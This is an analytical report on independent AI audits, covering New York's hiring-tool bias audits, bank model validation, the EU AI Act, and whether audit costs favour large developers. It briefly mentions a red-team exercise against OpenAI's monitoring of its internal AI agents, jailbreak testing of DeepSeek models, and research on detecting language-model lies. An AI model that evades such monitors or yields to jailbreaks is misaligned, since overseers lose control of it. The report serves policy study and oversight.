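The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the result.

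The audit is a fairly simple calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool advances, then divides each group's share by the highest share to get an "impact ratio". If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the men's rate is 0.5 and the women's is 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

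Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although the result could help someone sue under other laws.

#### The search for posted audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, measured how many employers had published audits or notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents at 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The team checked the students' findings and contacted employers to catch mistakes.

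The researchers found audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and provides little information about restaurants or small shops. It also included employers that an earlier search had linked to audits, so the 5% is probably higher than it would be in a random sample of similar employers.

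The researchers explain that a document could be missing for seven possible reasons, so nobody can conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The right-hand column of this table shows how the law's terms apply to each reason.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it has misread the law |
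| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, and this explains only a missing notice |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

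The third reason appears to be important. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could rent the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its decision-making. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but, in order to comply, not for New York jobs.

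An employer also has a reason not to publish an audit it has paid for, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, which the study puts at $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results fit that account, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, while some auditors said many tools on the market would fail that test. The researchers can't rule out other explanations, such as faulty measurement.

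#### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, but not all such software makes decisions in a way the law covers, so the shortfall in audits is smaller than these figures suggest.

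Three of the eleven auditors in the data, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The results in this larger collection were less favourable than those in the first. Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if a single one is low. The results also show that some employers were willing to publish unfavourable numbers.

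The audits often didn't show how a tool affected the deployer's own applicants. City rules allow employers that use the same tool to pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seem to contain results from the same analyses. If each employer sets its own pass mark, the shared ratio may not be accurate for any of them.

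Auditors could use test data where real data were insufficient, and did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should be about the same on average for every group, so this audit could show almost nothing about whether the tool was fair.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8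 in the worst case. Applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when the researchers assumed instead that they resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%. That is still a large share, given that some vendors advertised their audits as proof of fairness.

#### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

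This is partly because the department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to start investigations, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. To complain, a rejected candidate would also have had to know that software had screened them and which office to contact.

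The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Better enforcement should help with employers that plainly use a covered tool and have no audit. It will help less with the 23 that told Wright's team the law did not cover them, unless officials also examine how those employers reach their decisions. The city keeps no central register of audits. A register would at least make it possible to count the employers that accept the duty.

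The prospect of tougher enforcement may lead to more audits that the public never sees. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers run a "privileged review" of their existing audits, meaning one that legal confidentiality can protect. This kind of external assessment may well improve an employer's practice, but it won't appear in counts based on websites.

### Banks and public agencies

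American banks have faced required independent review for longer than employers have. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main bank supervisors, issued guidance on the models that banks use to make loans, value assets and measure risk. It called for validation by people who neither built nor used the model and had enough standing to challenge those who did. Supervisors could take the guidance into account when examining a bank, although it was not a statute.

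A bank could have a model validated "independently" by outsiders or by its own staff, as long as they did not answer to the model's builders. ONC compares hospitals' arrangements with the "three lines of defense" in financial services, which are front-line staff, risk management teams and internal auditors, all of whom can be bank employees. A bank might therefore review every model thoroughly without ever commissioning an external assessment, and still answer yes to a survey question about whether it had an "independent review".

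A bank's validators can see the model, the data and the decisions it affects. But the bank pays them, so the arrangement relies on a banking supervisor who can ask to see their work. The New York hiring law, by contrast, requires an outside auditor but allows the audit to be a narrow calculation on someone else's data.

The clearest audit requirement for public agencies comes from Local Law 144, which covers city agencies as well as private employers, according to Wright and colleagues. An agency that screens job applicants with a covered tool therefore needs an independent bias audit. Most government AI is used for other purposes. Government Technology describes New York State agencies using it to monitor prisoners' phone calls, catch fraudulent driving licence applications and assist older people.

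New York state comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited how state agencies managed AI systems from January 2019 to November 2024 and found too little central guidance and oversight. A follow-up audit of New York City came out in 2026 and, according to City & State (2026), raised concerns that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city responded that its latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. A longer list could reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and officials who rely on agencies' own reports can't easily tell which.

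These are outside audits by an official with no commercial interest in the outcome. However, they assess how a government supervises its AI, and take place after agencies have started using it. They don't test whether a fraud detector wrongly flags some people more than others, and agencies don't need the comptroller's approval to start using one.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when organisations use it for tasks such as hiring, grading students, scoring credit or deciding who receives public benefits. AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, is also high-risk. All of these systems need a conformity assessment before sale.

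For most of the high-risk purposes listed in the EU AI Act, Article 43 lets the system's maker carry out the assessment itself. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies, the Act's outside assessors, as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems across fields from healthcare to employment, which suggests much more outside assessment than the Act requires.

| System | Who does the conformity assessment | Start date in the 2024 Act | Latest start date the Commission proposed in November 2025 |
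|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The maker, if it fully applies recognised technical standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

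The Commission proposed the later dates partly because the technical standards were not ready. Buyers should check what happened to that proposal before asking a vendor for proof of compliance. The standards also affect how much outside assessment there will be, because the maker of a biometric system can avoid using a notified body only if it has standards to apply.

None of these routes requires an ordinary deployer to hire an assessor. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. Public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score people's credit, must also assess how the system is likely to affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, but they can do this themselves. A deployer takes on the maker's duties if it puts its own name on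 the system or changes it substantially.

The same CV-ranking tool could therefore face very different checks in New York and Berlin. New York requires an outside auditor to calculate the tool's impact ratios but doesn't require anyone to examine its security or documentation. In Berlin, the maker has to consider accuracy, security, data quality and human oversight, but can do so without an outside auditor. Neither city requires an independent test of how the tool behaves with a particular employer's applicants.

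### Firms in general

Figures for businesses outside these sectors mostly cover companies that sell AI checks, rather than those that use them. The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, from November 2024, estimated that 524 UK firms supplied AI assurance, its term for services and tools that check whether AI is trustworthy. Only 84 specialised in it. The others included consultancies, AI developers and companies that check AI as a sideline, so the total overstates the number of firms a buyer could hire for an independent audit.

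The number of sellers also doesn't show how many businesses buy. One consultancy might serve hundreds of clients, and some of the 524 firms may sell mostly software that a company's own staff use to monitor AI. The government judged that demand was limited partly because buyers didn't understand AI's risks, or the value of checking for them, well enough. In 2025 it also identified problems with supply, including uncertain quality, too few skilled people and assessors' limited access to information about the systems they examine.

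Deployers have particular difficulty giving auditors access. An employer that rents a hiring tool can't give its auditor the vendor's code or training data, and Wright and colleagues note that an auditor working for a New York employer typically lacks both. The employer can supply its own applicants' results, which are enough to calculate impact ratios but not to explain them. If the ratios are poor, it can ask the vendor for a fix, change how it uses the scores, or stop using the tool. A large customer might get the fix, but a firm with 30 employees will more likely have to choose between the other two options or rely on a certificate that the vendor has bought.

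Firm size probably affects demand in other ways too, though there is little evidence for this. An audit has fixed costs, such as agreeing its scope and preparing the data, which a large firm can spread over thousands of decisions. Small firms also make too few decisions for some statistics to be reliable. A shop that hires six people a year can't tell from its own data whether a tool treats groups differently. New York's pooled audits are a sensible answer to that problem, as long as the firms in the pool use the tool in the same way and readers can see how much data came from each.

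American hospitals that belong to multi-hospital systems report much more testing than independent hospitals, even though most buy at least some models from outside. A group of independent hospitals, or a trade association of small employers, could also share an assessor and have it test the tool on each member's data. That would cost more than a single pooled audit, but members would learn whether the tool worked for them.

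## Whether the practice favours large developers

People who say that outside testing favours large developers may mean any of four things, and each depends on different facts.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Large developers use external assessment more | Public records reflect real use, and size explains the difference |
| Large developers find it easier | Much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size |
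| Large developers gain a competitive advantage from it | Buyers, insurers or governments reward it by more than it costs |
| Smaller firms' lower use leaves more risk unchecked | Their systems are risky, testing would reduce the risk, and nobody else already checks them |

### Who uses it more

METR names five companies, all large, with which it has piloted assessments of frontier risk: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The AI Agent Index similarly lists clearly documented outside testing for three of the ten agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for none of the other 20.

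But among companies that could all afford a test, size is a poor guide to which ones use external testing, since Alibaba, Microsoft and SAP had no better record than the small firms. Having a model near the frontier seems to matter more. Evaluators such as METR prefer the strongest models, so a small company with the world's best model would probably find testers quickly, while a software giant with an average model might not.

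These records include only what companies disclose, and some small firms are probably testing without disclosing it. But unless the result was bad, a firm that pays for a test to win customers has good reason to advertise it, as Fieldguide did with its AIUC-1 certificate. The claim therefore holds fairly well for disclosed testing by AI developers. It is unproven for hospitals, banks and employers, because the available surveys don't separate testing by outside assessors from testing by an organisation's own staff.

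### The cost of a test relative to revenue

A simple formula shows why a large developer might find outside testing easier:

burden = releases per year × (fee + internal staff cost) ÷ revenue

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer releases two models a year, and for each it pays an evaluator $400,000 and uses $100,000 of its own staff's time. The yearly cost is $1 million, which is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion.

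| Case, with two releases a year | Fee per release | Staff cost per release | Burden at $20 million revenue | Burden at $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative paid test | $400,000 | $100,000 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Free government test | $0 | $100,000 | 1% | 0.002% |
| Low estimate for an AAL-1 audit | $300,000 | $100,000 | 4% | 0.008% |
| High estimate for an AAL-1 audit | $600,000 | $100,000 | 7% | 0.014% |

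The staff figure in the table is only a placeholder, and the last two rows use the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the lightest of their audit levels. The US Chamber of Commerce gave a similar figure, "hundreds of thousands of dollars", in comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Another group told the agency that these costs were modest compared with the cost of developing AI. A writer at AEI, a Washington think tank, calls estimates of what AI laws cost companies "notoriously unreliable".

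A free government test cuts the small company's burden from 5% to 1%, but that is still 500 times the large company's burden. In practice the gap may be wider, because METR and the government testers charge nothing but mostly test the leading developers. A small developer that METR has no time for would have to pay a commercial firm. On the table's numbers, its burden would be 5%, compared with 0.002% for the large company.

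Comparing the cost of testing with revenue can overstate the burden. A start-up that earns $20 million but spends $300 million a year of its investors' money would use only 0.3% of its spending on two tests. The cost is a real obstacle mostly for companies without that backing, such as a 20-person firm that fine-tunes an open model for lawyers.

Outsiders can also supply skills that a small company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the purposes of third-party work, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes assurance firms as serving companies without the capability in house. A small developer may therefore benefit more from a test than a large one. But it still pays a larger share of its income for the test, and it needs at least one person who can specify what to test and understand the results.

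### Measured costs under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

There is better data on financial auditing. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on that assessment. Because of the cost, Congress later exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, along with many young companies, from the outside auditor's report.

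GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, followed 98 companies that lost the exemption. Their total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, compared with $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after. Fees rose the year before partly because some companies paid auditors to check their controls early. One exempt biotechnology company expected that losing the exemption would double its fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

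The burden is heavier for small companies, but nowhere near 500 times heavier. According to Fox News, GAO found in 2006 that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion. The gap is smaller than the formula suggests because auditors charge more to examine bigger and more complicated companies. A 2023 survey cited by GAO found that internal costs also rise with size, averaging $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion and about $1.8 million at larger ones.

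Fees for AI audits probably rise with size too. OpenAI has more models, staff and internal systems to examine than a start-up does, so the formula exaggerates the difference by assuming equal fees. First-year costs may also overstate the long-term burden. GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of the auditor's report had fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004. Regulators had replaced the auditing standard in 2007, partly to remove unnecessary procedures.

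Some small companies avoided the costs entirely. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, also quoted by Fox News, said higher costs had led more small listed companies to go private. GAO concluded in its 2006 report that the effect on small companies' access to capital was still unclear.

A first AI audit would be harder for a small firm than one would expect from GAO's figures, for two reasons. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, but nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for dangerous capabilities. The companies GAO studied were also adding one task to an audit they already bought every year, whereas a small AI company would usually be starting from nothing. However, the AI audit laws so far don't cover small firms. GAO also warns that its samples don't represent all listed companies.

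### How testing could become an advantage

The most obvious advantage is in winning customers. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to stand out when governments and regulated industries choose suppliers, and they expect companies that build on those developers' models to benefit too. According to a 2026 Fortune article, independent verification will become a trusted signal, much as financial audits did, and will let insurers cover frontier AI risks that they can't currently assess.

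Those are predictions, and there is little direct evidence from AI sales. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a global survey in which 54% of people were wary of AI. This suggests that reassurance has value, but it doesn't show that an audit provides it. The closest evidence from financial auditing is mixed. GAO asked credit rating agencies about exempt companies that voluntarily buy the auditor's report. Representatives of two agencies said it would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, and another said it might not affect the rating.

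Large developers can also help write the tests. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. It also takes part in the international standards committee on AI, a consortium led by NIST, and several industry bodies. A start-up can't spare people for that many meetings. If the criteria end up resembling what OpenAI already does, OpenAI will meet them cheaply, although nothing suggests it has skewed them in its favour. Appia's specifications will be open, so small firms could save money by using them too.

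Contact with government may give large developers a bigger advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the US government had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, and that large companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A developer that knows what reviewers will look for can prepare its model and paperwork. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the government to publish the framework, which would remove this advantage at almost no cost.

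Hatheway notes that research organisations without ties to AI companies often can't get full access to models and training data. The leading developers therefore influence which evaluators gain experience, and those evaluators learn most about those developers' systems.

#### Market concentration after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a test of whether a costly rule can move business towards big suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggest it could, because larger firms have more resources for compliance and business customers may prefer larger suppliers for their better products.

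*Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. It reports that websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15% in the week after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

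The websites could be fined for what their vendors did, and many responded by keeping the well-known ones. A hospital or bank that fears liability for an AI tool might likewise choose the developer with the longest list of outside testers, even if no law required small developers to be tested.

The GDPR was not an audit requirement, however, and it applied to companies of nearly every size. A website can drop a vendor by deleting some code, while a hospital might need years to change its records system, so any shift among AI suppliers would probably be slower and perhaps harder to reverse. The 2018 rebound is a reason to distrust measurements from the first few months after a new rule.

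### How the burden could fall on large developers

Outside testing can cost a large developer much more than the fee. Suppose, again for illustration, that each new model raises a company's revenue by 5% and each test delays the release by three weeks. With two releases a year, the delays would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue about $58 million, against $1 million for the tests. A company with $20 million in revenue would lose only about $115,000 to the delays. With delay included, the total burden is about 0.6% of revenue for the large company and 5.6% for the small one, so the small company's burden is about nine times as large, instead of 500 times.

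Large developers also face more public criticism. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A developer that allows no outside testing avoids this kind of publicity, though its monitoring may be worse. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will pay for audits while careless ones make similar safety claims for less.

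Using outside evaluators can also create legal exposure, because their files could contain evidence that a company would not have recorded itself. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI agents, and that it also plans to demand information from the evaluator METR.

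It is hard to say which effect is larger. The leading developers keep inviting evaluators, which suggests they expect to benefit overall, or at least to avoid something worse, such as stricter regulation. But they also negotiate hard over what evaluators may publish, which they would have less reason to do if testing were simply good advertising.

### Whether audit rules entrench incumbents

Voluntary testing lets a small company decide whether the benefit is worth the price. A legal duty removes that choice, so critics worry more about audit rules. Amy Bos testified against the Illinois bill for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). She argued that frontier AI safety had no recognised standards, licences or auditors, so companies would have to buy undefined audits from a profession that did not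 exist yet. She said investors would look elsewhere and start-ups would suffer more than large incumbents, which could absorb the cost.

Her point about missing standards is good, but her point about start-ups doesn't fit the Illinois law, which requires audits only once yearly revenue reaches $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2% of its revenue. Investors seem unlikely to abandon a promising start-up because it might one day have to pay that.

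The federal FRONTIER Act would cover smaller companies, down to those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The same audit would cost such a company 2% of its revenue, though only about 0.3% of its yearly AI spending. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's tiers, arguing that companies outside the frontier, the vast majority of the industry, would have no duties.

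Some critics accept that the thresholds spare small firms today but worry about later rules. AI Central's newsletter describes the White House accord as a list of things its signatories already do. If Congress turned that list into law, the signatories would already comply, while developers of open models and mid-sized rivals would have to build the same structures from nothing. The newsletter adds that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the large companies' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

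The newsletter overstates how ready the signatories are, since Nvidia and xAI had promised or disclosed much less outside assessment than OpenAI and Anthropic. A law based on the accord might therefore give OpenAI and Anthropic a bigger advantage over other large companies than over start-ups. Consistent with this, neither company joined the industry lobbying against the Illinois audit, and OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. But both may sincerely believe that rivals should take more care, so their behaviour doesn't settle the argument about motives.

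Developers below the thresholds could still be affected by a shortage of assessors. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, another opinion newsletter, illustrates this with bridge inspections. If only three firms could inspect bridges and every appointment took nine months, the delay would amount to a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very largest developers would need a licensed assessor, but they could hire most of the qualified people. A small developer that wanted a voluntary test to reassure a customer would then wait longer or pay more. The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill includes a yearly GAO report on the market for assessors.

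Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same market. They argue that the EU should make outside assessment mandatory because guaranteed demand would attract new evaluators and lower prices. Smaller developers would gain most, since they can't hire their own cybersecurity experts and social scientists. Start-ups that build on other companies' models would also gain, because they can't demand proof of safety from large developers, which offer them "take it or leave it" terms.

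The disagreement is largely about timing. A new law creates demand for evaluators on a fixed date, but training an evaluator takes years. Prices could easily rise at first and fall later, and a small firm might not survive until they fall. A mandate that starts with the largest companies and gives evaluators time to grow reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. Illinois starts with the largest companies but gives only about 18 months' notice.

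Thresholds can also leave out some large developers. King points out that a venture could spend more than $10 billion on research and, with no revenue yet, escape the bill's strictest tier. He wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough to place a developer in that tier. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model without being covered. Counting spending and letting officials lower the threshold would both make sense for safety, but they would also bring newcomers under the rules sooner, adding a little to the entrenchment that the thresholds were meant to prevent.

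### Whether smaller firms leave more risk unchecked

Less testing at small firms matters only if it misses dangers that more testing would have found. It probably misses few dangerous capabilities, because tests of the strongest models also indicate the limits of weaker models and of products built on the tested models.

US CAISI found even DeepSeek's most secure model far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and DeepSeek has not disclosed arranging any outside testing itself. The greatest unchecked risk probably lies with developers like DeepSeek, most of which are not tiny firms. Their models are good enough to be useful to criminals, but evaluators test them late or not at all.

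A very small company that screens six applicants a year with an untested tool can do little harm alone, but if thousands of such companies use the same tool, the harm adds up without any of them seeing it. Asking each company to commission an audit would be a poor use of money, because the vendor can test the tool once, on far more data.

The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption gives some evidence about what happens when small firms skip an outside check. In 100 cases GAO examined in which companies had to correct published accounts, 73% of the exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. With samples this small, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two groups were alike.

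In the larger and more informative dataset, an average of 4.0% of young exempt companies made material corrections each year from 2014 to 2016, against 1.5% of the largest companies. But other small exempt companies had a rate of 2.5%, slightly below the 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed the auditor's report. Youth seems to explain the young companies' higher rate at least as much as the missing audit does, and the same is plausible for AI companies.

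Testing may also catch less than its supporters hope. GAO cites a study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them and given the rest a favourable opinion. AI assessors have a harder job, since it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

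Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market in auditors will always reward speed and low cost. His example, like Zeltser's, is credit ratings before 2008, when banks could switch to a more compliant agency and the penalties came too late to change anyone's behaviour. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the economics of responsible AI, raises the possibility that organisations adopt audits because they look legitimate, while auditor and client both benefit from the appearance of rigour.

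If those critics are right, extending today's audits to every small firm would add cost and false confidence. But an audit that gives warning in a third of bad cases is still worth having when the possible harm is large, so their objections apply most strongly to cheap audits of low-risk products. Testing a near-frontier open model for jailbreak resistance is still a sensible use of an evaluator's time.

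### Remedies for the cost gap

| Remedy | What it reduces for a small firm | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The fee | Staff time, and the question of whom to test first |
| Shared test infrastructure | The fee and some staff time | Tests specific to one product |
| Scaled requirements | The number of tests the law demands | Untested systems below the threshold |
| Relying on the model maker's tests | Almost the whole cost, for risks in the underlying model | Risks from the product's own tools, data and settings |

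Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes with their own computing resources and both government and philanthropic funding. This would help small developers only if the institutes reserved some capacity for them. Otherwise the institutes would probably test the strongest models first, as METR does. Small firms would also have to trust the institutes with unreleased products, which would be easier if no competitor funded the institutes.

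Shared tests can be very cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives costs for HELM, a public set of language model tests that Stanford released in 2022. Running a model through HELM cost between $85 and $10,926 in usage charges, depending on the model. Even the top figure is a small fraction of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. This comparison favours shared tests, because HELM's questions need only a written answer, whereas tests of agents involve long tasks and many attempts. Developers also pay again each time they test a new version during training. A public test may leak into training data, so a shared service would need to keep some questions private.

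Small firms might also save money by giving auditors a cheaper kind of help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with varying access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another. For detecting lies by language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit.

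A vendor that needs a fairness audit could therefore allow many queries and avoid the expense of opening its model securely, but that would not reassure a customer who suspects the vendor of cheating. The fairness result also comes from 1,650 very small models trained on artificial data, so an auditor should check it on a real hiring tool before relying on it.

Legislators can scale requirements by factors besides revenue. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes considering how severe the risk is, how many people a system affects, whether they can reverse its decisions, and how sensitive the data are. It adds that cost alone should never excuse a company from minimum protections for fundamental rights. These criteria would cover a tiny company with a dangerous product, which a revenue threshold would miss. They are harder to apply, since a company knows its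 revenue but may disagree in good faith with a regulator about how severe a risk is.

The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of scaling requirements to company size. One study that GAO reviewed found that lighter rules let young companies invest more in research and development. Others found that investors, who knew less about these companies, wanted better terms for buying their shares. Companies that outgrew the exemption then faced a sudden rise in fees. A gradual scale, with a document review before a full audit, would make that rise less abrupt.

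LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, suggests another kind of trigger, in which a rule would take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. Small firms would then avoid the years when compliance is most expensive. This would suit paperwork such as publishing a safety framework. It suits testing less well, at least for now, because METR and Redwood considered their AI agents far less reliable than human researchers when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Delay would also leave a gap in protection if the risks arrive before the automation does.

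LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to carry liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors, so that an insurer with its own money at stake assesses the risk. Premiums could reflect how much harm a company might do, which would be fairer to small firms than a flat fee. But insurers say they lack reliable assessments to base prices on, so somebody would still have to pay for the early testing.

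The cheapest way to help the many companies that build on another developer's model is for that developer to publish more of what its testers found. Soder and Oueslati argue that the cost of assessment is minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training, and that shifting assessment to smaller firms would kill innovation. With those findings, a product maker could spend its own small budget on questions that only it can answer, such as what its agent could do with a customer's email account. This depends on the developer saying which version the outside testers examined and with which safeguards, and telling its customers when either changes.
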